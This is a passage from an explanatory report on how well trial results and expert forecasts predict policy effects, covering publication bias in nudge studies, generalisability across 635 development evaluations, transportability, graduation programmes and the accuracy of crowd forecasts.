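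The practitioners predicted the journal trials less accurately, with a median prediction of 3.3 points against an actual average of 8.7. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that each group extrapolated from the trials it knew best. But 3.3 is close to the 3.9 points they estimate for the journal nudges without selective publication, so the practitioners may have been roughly right about those nudges but underestimated how selectively journals publish.

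Someone can also know the average effect of nudges without knowing which nudge works better. Each respondent saw three of 14 example nudges, usually with a picture of the letter or email, and predicted the effect of each. The median predictions tended to be higher for nudges with larger effects, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance, and it was about the same for experienced and inexperienced forecasters. Fourteen examples are too few to settle whether people can rank nudges, but there is now a wider record of human forecasts on this question.

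### Who gets the nudge and what gets counted

Saccardo and colleagues offer two more reasons why nudges look weaker at scale. They analysed 123 RCTs, 65 by academics and 58 by a government agency, and two large trials of text messages about COVID-19 vaccination.

One reason is that a nudge works best on people who are already inclined to act but have put it off. A reminder can help someone who forgot to book a vaccination, but it gives someone who distrusts vaccines little reason to book one. Saccardo and colleagues measured this inclination by take-up in the control group. Effects grew as control-group take-up rose to about 30%, then shrank, presumably because fewer people were left to persuade. Academics tended to study more willing groups, with control-group take-up 14 percentage points higher than in the government trials. The April 2025 version of the paper calls this inclination "baseline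 motivation". A revised version, *Who Moves and How* (2025), calls it "baseline propensity", which is a safer term because take-up measures people's behavior rather than their motives.

It may also explain why similar messages failed elsewhere. In the first California trial, about 30% of the patients who got no reminder were vaccinated in the state within four weeks, and reminders had some effect. A trial in Rhode Island sent similar texts to people who were still unvaccinated a month or two after every adult became eligible. Only 2% of its control group got a first dose during the study, and the texts had no detectable effect.

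The other reason is substitution, which occurs when a nudge changes where or when people do something they would have done anyway. The first California trial, with 187,134 patients of the health system UCLA Health, measured the same reminder in several ways:

- Vaccinations at UCLA Health within four weeks rose by 2.8 points.
- Vaccinations anywhere in California within four weeks rose by 1.0 point.
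- Vaccinations anywhere in California within eight weeks rose by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Most of the extra patients at UCLA Health would apparently have got the vaccine elsewhere or a little later. Earlier vaccination still had value in a pandemic. But a forecaster who took the 2.8 as the rise in Californians vaccinated would have been badly wrong, even though the trial was large and the estimate precise.

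Across the 123 trials, nudges had effects about 4 points larger when researchers counted only some of the ways people could do what the nudge encouraged, and about 7 points larger when they stopped counting within a week. Academics were more likely than the government to do both. When Saccardo and colleagues adjusted for these measurement choices and for take-up in the control group, the gap between academic and government trials fell from 5.7 to 3.0 points. Both adjustments still narrowed the gap when they also corrected for publication bias. But the explanations overlap, so this reduction can't be added to the 70% that DellaVigna and Linos attribute to publication bias.

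### Learning from a selective record

An AI system that learns about nudges from journal articles will overestimate their effects unless something corrects for which results journals publish. If it used the published average, it would predict a gain of 8.7 points for a city where 1.4 is more likely. That error could change a ranking, since officials also weigh nudges against taxes and subsidies. A subsidy that reliably raised take-up by 5 points would look weaker than a nudge if the system used the journal figure and much stronger if it used the units' figure, although the nudge would cost almost nothing. Discounting the published average by instinct may not be enough. The academics in the survey expected 7 points in journals and 4 in the units, so they expected a drop but greatly underestimated it.

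Ordinary shrinkage does not solve the problem either, because it pulls noisy estimates towards the published average, which is itself too high. A system could use trial sizes to estimate what selection has removed, as DellaVigna and Linos did, but the answer depends on the method. Their main model removes about two thirds of the gap between journals and nudge units, while a simpler calculation in the same article, which estimates what each group of trials would find with unlimited samples, removes all of it. It would be better to learn from complete records, such as those of the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which publishes the results of all its trials, including the failures.

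A corrected average is still little help in choosing a nudge. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) discusses "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias", a reanalysis of another large collection of nudge studies that put the average effect at only 0.04 SD after correction. In the same kinds of models, effects vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. With a spread that wide, many nudges could work well and others could backfire.

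Adjusting for missing studies also does not account for real declines in a programme's effect. Most of the fall from 8.7 to 1.4 points was not a real decline, because the typical nudge had never achieved 8.7. In Kenya, however, contract teachers produced a gain under the charity and a near-zero result under the ministry. The same researchers measured both results in one trial and published both, so no adjustment for missing studies could have predicted the drop.

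## What 635 evaluations show about carrying results from place to place

Two programmes, contract teachers and migration loans, cannot show how often results fail to carry over to a new place. The economist Eva Vivalt built a data set large enough to measure this. In 2012 she founded AidGrade, a non-profit that collects the results of impact evaluations, which estimate a programme's effect by comparing people who got it with people who did not. *Eva Vivalt’s research suggests social science findings don’t generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that the collection holds 15,024 estimates from 635 papers. The papers cover 20 kinds of programme in developing countries, including cash transfers, bed nets, deworming, school meals, contract teachers and microfinance. In slides for a 2019 conference, Vivalt counts 474 RCTs among them. Researchers have since used these data to judge AI forecasts.

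Vivalt grouped results that shared both a programme and an outcome, such as the effect of school meals on test scores. This excluded most of the collection, because researchers studying the same programme often measured different outcomes. Only 251 papers belonged to a group of at least three.

### Predicting one study from the others

One way to test how well results carry over is to hide a study and predict its result from the rest of its group. Suppose three studies of school meals found gains of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 SD. If the 0.30 study is hidden, the other two average 0.075, so the prediction is 0.225 too low. Hiding the 0.05 and 0.10 studies in turn gives errors of 0.15 and 0.075. The square root of the mean squared error is 0.16 SD, slightly more than the average effect of 0.15. Vivalt used the two-level model described earlier instead of a plain average, so precise studies counted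 for more.

The errors in her data were larger than those in this example. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, gives the figures from her 2020 article. In the median group, an inference from one similar study had the right sign 61% of the time, and a simple prediction of the size of an effect was off by about 249%. These results are somewhat worse than those in the slides from the year before, which had 67% and 215%.

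A single study is a poor predictor of the sign of another study's effect, even when most effects are positive. If three quarters of the studies in a group find a positive effect, two studies picked at random will agree on the sign only 62.5% of the time. Always predicting a positive effect would be right 75% of the time.

The error in size matters more for ranking. For a school programme with an average effect of 0.10 SD, an error of 249% is about 0.25 SD. With errors that large, a district choosing between tutoring (average effect 0.15 SD) and breakfast (0.10 SD) would pick the better programme about 56% of the time.

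That probably overstates how far off a well-informed forecaster would be. The predictions used only the type of programme and the outcome, so large and small cash transfers counted as the same programme. AidGrade recorded details such as the size of the transfer, but papers reported them too rarely for Vivalt to use them much. Percentage errors also become very large when the average effect is close to zero.

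Some groups were much more predictable than others. In the slides, Vivalt sorts them by the size of the average effect and the spread of true effects (τ²), and gives the probability of getting the sign right. The number of groups is in brackets.

| Average effect | Small spread | Medium spread | Large spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.69 (14) | 0.54 (4) | 0.53 (1) |
| Medium | 0.77 (4) | 0.62 (10) | 0.53 (5) |
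| Large | 0.98 (1) | 0.81 (5) | 0.66 (13) |

Only one group had the ideal combination of a large average effect and a small spread. Programmes with larger average effects usually had more variable effects, so the sign of their effects was hardly easier to predict than for programmes with small, steady effects. The predicted sign was right at least 90% of the time for only a few groups, including the effects of bed nets on malaria, conditional cash transfers on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance.

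For most microfinance outcomes, the sign of the effect was only slightly more predictable than a coin toss. VoxDev's *Rafe Meager*, a page on that economist's work, describes the variation between microcredit trials as only moderate. These can both be true because, when the average effect is near zero, even moderate variation will put many places on either side of zero.

*What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us...*, an early blog post by Vivalt about the project, reports a more encouraging result. Vivalt compared her predictions with the hidden results. After a correction for noise, a result predicted to be 0.10 higher than another was 0.06 to 0.07 higher on average. The predictions therefore helped identify which results would be larger, but individual results varied so widely around them that the predictions explained little of the total variation.

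Readers of a single paper get little warning of this. *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics* (Schorfheide and You, 2025) uses estimates from earlier studies to predict those from later ones across many groups of studies. It finds that the uncertainty economists report does not match how often results fall within the stated range.

### What explains the differences

Vivalt attributes only about 9% of the variation to sampling noise, so larger trials would leave most of it in place. She also found surprisingly little evidence of publication bias, particularly among the RCTs. Development programmes seem to differ in this respect from the journal nudges, whose published effects were too large mainly because of selective publication.

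If the differences are real, knowing more about each study should help predict them. Vivalt's abstract describes heterogeneity as "appreciably reduced" once study characteristics are taken into account, but in her slides she calls the improvement modest, which fits the figures there better. For ten groups of studies, she picked the one characteristic that best fitted the results and estimated how much variance in true effects remained. The variance fell by more than half in two groups, fell by less than a tenth in three, and rose in two. The two large reductions were for deworming and children's weight, in groups of only nine and five studies, so the best of several characteristics could fit well by luck. In the largest group, 36 studies of conditional cash transfers and enrolment, the variance fell by about a fifth.

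This is well short of what a forecaster needs. In the earlier example of tutoring and breakfast, explaining half the variance in local effects raised the chance of picking the better programme to about three in four, but a single recorded characteristic seldom explains that much.

On average, effects were about 0.06 SD smaller when a government ran the programme than when a charity or academic team did, or about 0.05 after allowing for sample size. That is around half the median effect Kraft found in education trials. The comparison is not randomized, and governments may take on different programmes or harder places. Using this gap as a rule of thumb would also have overestimated the ministry's result in Kenya. Subtracting 0.05 from the charity's gain of 0.18 SD gives 0.13 for the ministry, but its measured gain was 0.02.

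Geography explained less than most officials would expect. In the comments on *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development...*, a forum post about her work, Vivalt wrote that a result from Kenya does not generalize very well even to Kenya. An official who insists on a trial from the same country may therefore gain little. Vivalt made an exception for some health programmes, whose effects depend on how common a disease is locally.

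### How far to trust a trial from elsewhere

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that even a well-run trial does not by itself show where else its result will hold. Suppose tutoring raises scores by an average of 0.25 SD in a trial where 80% of the pupils are behind in mathematics. Every pupil might gain 0.25, or those who are behind might gain 0.30 and the others 0.05, which also averages 0.25. In a district where only 20% of pupils are behind, the average gain would be 0.25 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. We cannot tell from the trial's average alone which to expect.

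Vivalt (2015), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation*, writes the same problem as an equation in which some feature of the context changes what the programme does. When the feature is something each person either has or lacks, the equation becomes:

- average effect in a place = effect on people without the feature + extra effect on people with it × their share of the population

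Most studies report only the average. Vivalt adds that there may be many such features, and that they may depend on one another.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much effects vary in practice. The effects of bed nets on malaria varied little enough that an official could safely expect a benefit in a new country. That expectation is based on many trials in different places, which is consistent with Deaton and Cartwright's claim about what one trial can do.

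Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur, both development economists, go further and argue that weaker evidence from the right place can beat a trial from the wrong one. The two-level model gives a rough test. Suppose a trial elsewhere and a local study without random assignment are equally large, so that sampling noise affects both alike. The local study has some bias, because people who sign up for a programme differ from those who don't. The trial has no bias for its own site, but both that site and the new one depart from the overall mean, so the gap between them has a variance of 2τ². The local study wins if:

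bias² < 2τ²

When τ is 0.10 SD, the local study can be biased by up to 0.14 SD and still be a better guide than a single trial from another site. The limit drops to about 0.10 SD if the alternative is an average of many trials, because averaging removes the deviation specific to one site. When τ is 0.02 SD, the two limits are 0.03 and 0.02 SD, and few studies without random assignment are that accurate.

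So Pritchett and Sandefur are right when effects vary a lot and the local study is reasonably good. But the official usually doesn't know how much effects vary or how good the local study is. The lender's records in Bangladesh came from the right place and programme, but without a comparison group they didn't show that most of the effect had disappeared. Bias does less harm to a ranking, because any bias shared by all the options cancels out. Tutoring and breakfast probably wouldn't share the same bias, though, because keen families may seek out tutoring, while every pupil gets the breakfast.

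In reply to both arguments, Rachel Glennerster and Mary Ann Bates say that officials should carry over the mechanism, the reason a programme works, and not the size of its effect. They think mechanisms generalize better than effect sizes, and an official can check locally whether the conditions for a mechanism hold. A district considering tutoring could use its test scores to see how many pupils are behind, its timetable to see whether they could attend during the day, and its payroll to see whether it can hire tutors. These checks don't require a new trial and can quickly rule out a bad idea, such as serving breakfast to raise test scores in a district where nearly every child has already eaten.

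The migration loans are a harder test because the mechanism seemed to apply in the new districts of Bangladesh, yet the loans had no measurable effect there. Vivalt raised this kind of objection in the forum discussion, worrying that small details of implementation might often outweigh the benefit of knowing the mechanism, though she said she did not yet have convincing evidence of this. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, she was also sceptical of most explanations of why a programme worked in one place and not another, because people tend to come up with them afterwards.

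Later work on education partly supports her concern and also suggests a remedy. *Implementation Matters* pools studies of targeted instruction, which groups children by what they can already do instead of by age. Take-up in these studies, measured by attendance or by whether the materials were in the classroom, ranged from 8% to 90%. Fidelity, meaning how closely staff kept to the programme's core principles, ranged from 23% to 83%. If lessons raise the scores of children who attend by 0.50 SD, the average effect across all children offered them is 0.45 SD at 90% take-up and 0.04 SD at 8%. The lessons help attending children equally in both cases, but an effect of 0.04 SD would put the programme near the bottom of most rankings.

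According to VoxDev's summary of this work, measures of implementation explain much of the difference between studies and settings. Dee, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from a large American trial in *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment*. The trial tested a well-established support programme on 2,528 students in two city school districts. The overall effect on graduation was small and statistically insignificant, but results varied across sites with the timing and delivery of the programme. That analysis was exploratory, so this pattern is suggestive rather than established.

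Glennerster and Bates's approach therefore works best when the local check covers delivery as well as need. Delivery is harder to check because nobody can observe attendance at a programme that has not started. A forecaster has to predict attendance from the implementer's record, or a ministry has to run a small pilot with its own staff.

### Reweighting the effects

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who study causal reasoning, worked out when a result can move between populations and how to adjust it. They call the property transportability. In the simplest case, the forecaster takes the effect in each subgroup of the trial and reweights it by the make-up of the target population:

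effect in target = sum over subgroups of (effect in the subgroup × its share of the target population)

Their own notation is more general:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over z

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means giving people programme x regardless of what they would have chosen, and z is the subgroup. P refers to the trial population and P\* to the target population. The right-hand side weights each subgroup's trial results by its share of the target population, so nobody needs to have tried the programme there. To estimate the effect, the forecaster calculates the average outcome with the programme and subtracts the average without it.

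In the tutoring example, suppose the trial reported separate gains of 0.30 SD for pupils who were behind and 0.05 for the others.

| | Share behind | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 80% | 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.25 SD |
| New district | 20% | 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 | 0.10 SD |

If breakfast raises every pupil's score by 0.09 SD, tutoring still ranks first in the new district, but only just.

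The calculation assumes that, within each subgroup, the programme has the same effect in the new place as in the trial. Pearl and Bareinboim have the forecaster draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each point where the two places might differ. The formula already adjusts for a difference in how many pupils are behind, but it is invalid if the places differ in some other way that affects the outcome, unless the forecaster can adjust for that too. The trial must also have included every subgroup in the target population, because otherwise there is no effect to reweight for the missing subgroups.

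A change of implementer usually breaks this condition. Suppose the new district's tutors miss half their sessions and each subgroup gains half as much, 0.15 and 0.025 SD. The true average gain is then 0.05 SD, which makes breakfast the better choice. Even with correct pupil counts, the formula still gives 0.10 SD and ranks tutoring first, because it uses the old subgroup effects.

Something similar happened with the migration loans. Researchers trained a model on the first trial and applied it to the later population, which in effect reweighted many subgroups. The model predicted nearly twice the measured rise in migration. It adjusted for changes in the households but not for the change from a research team to loan officers.

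Accounting for delivery can fix the calculation in principle. If only the number of sessions differs, the district could run a short pilot, count the sessions pupils attend, and combine that count with the trial's evidence on the effects of different numbers of sessions. This requires better data than most papers contain. In her 2015 paper, Vivalt complained that most of them did not explain how a programme was supposed to work or give basic information about its context.

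DEVIDENCE, a joint project of two university research centres and Innovations for Poverty Action, is trying to fill part of this gap. It uses LLMs and ordinary code to extract treatment effects from development papers. A second model checks each field against the text, and scholars from low- and middle-income countries then validate the records. The project also catalogues the variables in the underlying surveys, which researchers would need in order to estimate subgroup effects. An AI system that had such records could attempt the reweighting without having to guess the subgroup effects from published averages.

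### Pooling twenty years of graduation programmes

When many trials of a programme exist, researchers can combine them statistically in a meta-analysis and estimate how much the effects vary. *Doing Better at Doing Good* (Carter, Jee and colleagues, 2026) does this for poverty graduation programmes, drawing on two decades of work. Its meta-analysis is Bayesian, which means it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow that range.

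Graduation programmes try to lift very poor households out of poverty for good. They provide a productive asset, training, access to savings, some money to live on at the start, and about 18 months of coaching. BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity, pioneered the model, and governments in more than 75 countries have adopted it. According to the World Bank's *Poverty reduction sorting through hype*, the best-known multi-country study found effects of 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations, depending on the outcome.

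Vivalt's slides describe a standard Bayesian calculation. The computer draws a plausible value for the spread of effects, τ, then a plausible average given that spread, then a true effect for each study. It repeats this thousands of times. To forecast the effect in a new place, it also draws an effect each time from the distribution with that average and spread, so the forecast reflects both the spread and the uncertainty about it.

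That doubt matters most for surprising results. Suppose the average effect of graduation programmes on consumption is 0.15 SD. If τ is known to be 0.10, the chance that a new programme's effect exceeds 0.40 SD is about 0.6%. If τ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.20, the chance rises to about 5%. When only a few trials exist, researchers can use evidence from other subjects to help estimate τ. *Meta analysis with a single trial* does this for medicine, using 18,368 trials from 1,635 meta-analyses to estimate how much the effects of one treatment typically vary between studies.

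Formal pooling can also correct expert judgement. Three economists who reviewed the microcredit trials in 2015 wrote that, judging by eye, pooling them would show significant increases in business size and profits. Meager pooled the trials formally in *Bayesian Hierarchical Analysis of Microcredit* and found that this prediction did not hold. An AI system that reads several trials and summarises them in words is also pooling by eye and could make the same mistake.

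A recent trial in India shows how far a graduation programme's results can depart from what earlier results would suggest. The government of Bihar, the country's poorest state, extended the model to 155,000 very poor households headed by women. *Does the Graduation Program Scale?* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2026) studied 129 groups of villages, of which the government had randomly chosen 63 to receive the programme first. Consumption per person rose by 0.38 to 0.44 SD, or 27 to 29%, and the gains lasted more than a year after the programme ended. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that a state-run version can match or exceed the charities' pilots. They filed their analysis plan after the first follow-up survey but before the second, and the two surveys gave similar results.

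Jeevika, the government agency in charge of the programme in Bihar, already supported more than a million women's savings groups and used them to deliver it. Lowering the forecast because a government was running the programme, or because Bihar had a reputation for weak administration, would have made the forecast less accurate. Anyone could have known about Jeevika's groups beforehand, but a data set that labels programmes only as "government-implemented" would put Jeevika in the same category as Kenya's education ministry.

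A cheaper version in Ethiopia did much worse. In *Can simpler, cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver?*, Leight, Gilligan and colleagues (2026) found modest gains in savings and livestock income but no sustained improvement in consumption or food security. They suggest that the smaller transfers and lighter support may have been too little, particularly in a place prone to shocks. Even the full programme had mixed results in Ethiopia. Banerjee and colleagues cite a follow-up that found its early gains had faded substantially after seven years because households in the comparison group caught up. The Bihar households have not yet been followed for that long.

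Programmes called "graduation" have effects on consumption that range from nothing lasting to more than 0.40 SD. An average of those two results would have been a poor forecast for either Bihar or Ethiopia. A pooled model can include the size of the transfer, the amount of coaching and the type of implementer, but it needs enough programmes to estimate the influence of each, and the three tend to vary together.

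Such models can at least rank programmes directly. A donor might be choosing between graduation programmes and plain cash. For cash, *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) pooled 115 studies of 72 programmes. The donor's analyst could use the models to draw an effect for each option in a new place, divide it by the option's cost, note which came out ahead, and repeat this many times. The share of draws in which graduation comes out ahead is the probability that it is better value for money there, provided the new place resembles those already studied.

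If that probability is close to one half, one more trial of either programme may not change it much. *Characterizing the File Drawer* (Bergman and Chowanajin, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about programmes that help parents support their children's schooling. These programmes are so cost-effective that a single new result is unlikely to dissuade anyone from adopting them, and new research is most valuable when it can explain why effects differ between settings.

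## Human forecasters on 100 research projects

Researchers can pool trials only when several exist. An official considering a new programme may have none, and has to ask people what they expect. BITSS, a research-transparency centre at the University of California, Berkeley, notes on its page *Forecasting Social Science Results* that policymakers often rely on expert forecasts to choose between options.

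These forecasts are the standard an AI adviser has to beat. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, argues that when there is no RCT, AI forecasts only need to improve on human ones. But a human forecast can be one adviser's guess or the average of thirty people's, and the average is much harder to beat.

### How the platform works

The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website that collects forecasts of research results before anyone knows them. It opened in 2020 under Eva Vivalt and Stefano DellaVigna, who compared nudges reported in journals with nudges run by government. Researchers post a survey about a study they are running, and forecasters read a description of the study and usually predict the effect of each treatment. A survey typically takes 5 to 20 minutes. Recent surveys asked about cash grants to small businesses in Iraq,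 tax exemptions on food in Papua New Guinea and a guaranteed income in Chicago. Some surveys are not about policy, such as one comparing the productivity of American and Indian factories.

Anyone can sign up, but the platform also recruits a panel to forecast regularly. The first panel grew to more than 90 academic researchers. DellaVigna (2025) shared a recruitment notice for its successor, offering $400 a year and a $300 bonus for high accuracy. McKenzie and Miguel's *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?* reports a median of 79 forecasts per completed project.

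Once a study has results, the platform's team can compare them with the forecasts. A public leaderboard lists the most accurate forecasters who agree to appear on it. Published results are estimates, so even a forecaster who knew the true effect exactly would seem to make mistakes. If a trial's standard error is 0.05 SD, that forecaster would miss the published result by about 0.04 SD on average.

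### Too optimistic, but informative

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts for these projects, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. The true overestimate could be larger if studies with disappointing results take longer to report and are therefore over-represented among the 34 projects without results.

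McKenzie and Miguel give two examples from their own research. Three programmes to reduce irregular migration from The Gambia had smaller effects than experts predicted, and housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan had no effect or a negative effect on some of the main outcomes. Irregular migration from The Gambia had fallen independently of the programmes, after a change of government, new European asylum rules and the pandemic, but local experts still believed it was much higher than it was. Experts who overestimate how many people would leave without a programme can easily overestimate how many it will stop.

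*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) examined five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists predicted experimental results. The scientists were no more accurate, and often less accurate, than simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect". Bowen found their predictions noisy as well as too high.

Forecasts can be less accurate than the "no effect" rule and still be useful, because forecasts with large errors can rank programmes correctly. The rule gives every programme the same forecast, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

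DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, randomly varied the survey format and found that it generally had little effect on forecasts. But people gave higher forecasts when the answer slider covered a wider range.

Forecasters can also remain optimistic despite contrary evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) quotes a study in which some randomly chosen forecasters learned that a pilot of the programme had found no effect. They barely changed their forecasts, and those who called themselves experts in the area were particularly resistant.

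### Who forecasts well

Academics on the platform were more accurate than other people. The first version of the paper, in November 2025, called their advantage slight, but the revised abstract omits that word. Expertise in the field of the study did not help. Similarly, in an earlier study, *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 experts forecast how well 15 monetary and non-monetary treatments would motivate people to work at a task. Experts with more citations, higher academic rank, a relevant field or experience of the setting were no more accurate.

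Knowing a subject does not help forecasters, possibly because specialists know the published results in their field, which may be inflated. The nudge-unit staff who predicted their own units' average so well had also seen the trials that never appeared in a journal.

Practice alone is not enough to make forecasters more accurate either. The motivated panel was more accurate than other forecasters, but DellaVigna and Vivalt found that repeat forecasters in general were not. The panel's greater accuracy could come from the pay, the kind of people who apply or the way the platform selects them. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because forecasters were not randomly assigned to the panel.

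Some individuals do seem to have real skill. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that accuracy was substantially correlated across studies, and they identified a group of consistently accurate "superforecasters". Luck could make a few of the 4,700 people look very accurate in one study, but it would not carry over to the next. *Predicting Experimental Results* used measures such as effort and demonstrated ability to select the best forecasters among students and online workers. This group beat the experts on forecasts that were not used to select them.

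Forecasters who said they were more confident were less accurate on average. Vivalt (2025) noted when announcing the paper that this differs from most earlier findings. Because the platform follows the same people from study to study, she and DellaVigna could trace the result to a subset of overconfident forecasters.

A small group can produce this pattern even if everyone else is more accurate when confident. Suppose ten people each make two forecasts. Eight of them are sure of one forecast, with an error of 0.08 SD, and unsure of the other, with an error of 0.12 SD. The other two are sure of both forecasts and are wrong by 0.25 SD each time. The confident forecasts then have an average error of 0.14 SD, against 0.12 SD for the unconfident ones. To tell whose confidence is a sign of accuracy, an official needs a record of how each person's earlier forecasts turned out.

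### Averaging, shrinking and weighting

A forecast can be wrong because of an error that most forecasters share, such as general optimism, or because of an error peculiar to one person. Averaging removes only the second kind. If the personal errors are independent:

expected squared error of the average = (shared error)² + (variance of personal errors ÷ number of forecasters)

Suppose every forecaster is too optimistic by 0.05 SD, and personal errors have a standard deviation of 0.20. One forecaster is typically off by 0.21 SD (√(0.05² + 0.20²)), the average of ten by 0.08, and the average of thirty by 0.06. Adding more forecasters can't reduce the error below the shared 0.05, so most of the gain comes from the first few people. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

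Shrinkage deals with the error that forecasters share. DellaVigna and Vivalt propose forecasts that are "appropriately shrunk" and give more weight to accurate forecasters. The platform describes shrinkage as pulling the crowd's forecast towards a realistic benchmark.

They see planning experiments as the main use. The number of people a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it has to detect. Researchers who expect an effect of 0.20 SD when the true effect is 0.10 will recruit a quarter of the people they need, and may well miss it.

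Shrinking every forecast by the same proportion doesn't change how the policies rank, so it is less useful for choosing between them than weighting forecasters by past accuracy, which can change the ranking. A common rule weights forecasters in inverse proportion to their past mean squared error. If one forecaster's error was 0.01 and another's was 0.04, the first gets 80% of the weight and the second gets 20%.

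| | Tutoring | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate forecaster | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Less accurate forecaster | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Plain average | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Tutoring ranks higher on the plain average, but breakfast ranks higher on the weighted one. With only two forecasters and such a small gap, neither ranking deserves much trust, but the example shows why a record of past accuracy matters more for ranking than a general correction for optimism.

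### Why trends are harder to predict

Social scientists did worse in two forecasting tournaments held during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues gave teams past data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias, and asked them to predict how each would change month by month over a year. The forecasts covered 12 social issues from May 2020 to April 2021, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The first tournament had 86 teams, and the second, held six months later with newer data, had 120.

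On average, the scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical models that projected the historical average, the latest value or a straight-line trend. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The more successful teams tended to have expertise in the subject, include several disciplines, use simple models and base their predictions on past data. On the prediction platform, by contrast, subject expertise made no difference.

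This result does not carry over directly to policy effects. Forecasting a trend means predicting the level of an outcome, which depends on everything that affects it. A treatment effect is a difference between two groups over the same period, so anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. If a pandemic lowers every pupil's score by 0.20 SD, a forecaster who did not foresee it will badly mispredict next year's scores. But if the forecaster knows that tutoring adds 0.10 SD, they will still predict its effect correctly, provided the pandemic does not also disrupt the tutoring.

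The trend forecaster does have the advantage of a long series of past values, and many social measures change so slowly that the latest value is already a good forecast. This helps the simple models as much as the scientists, and makes the models hard to beat. A new policy has no past values, so the nearest equivalent to using the latest value is to predict zero or the average effect of other programmes. Even this crude rule can be hard to beat, as in Bowen's comparison.

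Officials sometimes need both kinds of forecast. For example, a programme to discourage irregular migration from The Gambia could not prevent many journeys because few people would have left that year even without it.

### Putting rival policies in order

Neither of the main results from the 100 projects tests ranking. The average forecast could predict effects quite well across projects because forecasters know that some kinds of treatment have larger effects than others, even if they have no idea which of two designs for a tutoring programme works better.

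In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Nicholas Otis tested how well academic experts rank policies. He asked 863 of them, mostly economics faculty and doctoral students, to forecast the results of seven large RCTs in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, and collected 9,295 forecasts. The trials covered policies such as cash transfers, psychotherapy, soft-skills training and short nudges. The experts predicted the effect of each policy separately. Otis then took 161 pairs of policies, each from a single trial, and checked whether the policy with the higher forecast also had the larger measured effect.

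To see how much a crowd helps, he drew thousands of random groups of up to 30 experts from each trial's pool and ranked the pair by each group's average forecast.

| Who ranks the pair | All pairs | Pairs with clearly different results |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 65% right | – |
| Average of 10 experts | 82% right | 88% right |
| Average of 30 experts | 86% right | 92% right |

The last column covers only pairs whose results differed at the 10% significance level. Crowds do better on these pairs partly because, when two policies are close, chance can put the worse one ahead in the trial and make a correct forecast look wrong.

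One of the trials compared two ways to get people in Sweden vaccinated against COVID-19. A payment of about $24 raised the vaccination rate by just over 4 percentage points. Information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7 points, an increase that could be due to chance. Single experts ranked the payment first 55% of the time, but crowds of ten did so 95% of the time.

Averaging did much better here than voting would have. If each expert is right 55% of the time, a majority vote of ten is right only about 62% of the time (with ties settled by a coin toss). An average also reflects how large a difference each expert expects. Presumably the experts who favoured the payment expected it to do much better, while the others thought the two were close.

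A larger crowd does not always help. Otis explained that a growing crowd converges on the average belief of the whole pool, so if the experts lean the wrong way, adding more of them makes the wrong choice more certain. McKenzie and Miguel describe such a case in Sierra Leone, where researchers compared three ways of dividing incentives between community health workers and their supervisors, and most forecasters had picked one that did not work best.

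Performance also varied a lot between Otis's trials. Individual experts did quite well at comparing psychotherapy with cash in rural Kenya, but were right only about half the time about nudges to wear masks in the United States. The 161 pairs are also weaker evidence than 161 independent pairs would be, since many share a policy and all come from seven trials. Another seven trials might give a noticeably different average.

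*Predicting Experimental Results* reports similar evidence about crowds. The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results of the 15 treatments. If forecasts and results are normally distributed, a forecast with that correlation ranks about 78% of treatment pairs correctly. As a group, the experts predicted the results more accurately than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments.

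On Otis's figures, an AI system that picked the better policy 75% of the time would be more accurate than a typical expert but less accurate than a crowd of ten. Officials who could otherwise consult only one adviser might reasonably use it. Those with a few days could email ten economists instead, or average the system's forecast with the economists' forecasts, which should improve accuracy if the system makes different mistakes.

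All of these forecasters had an easier job than the district choosing between tutoring and breakfast. They compared policies within a single trial, with the same population and the same outcome, and they knew they were predicting the result of a researcher-run experiment. GiveWell had to forecast the effect of the migration loans at full scale, and its forecast was far too high even though it had good trials to work from.

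## Language models simulating the participants of survey experiments

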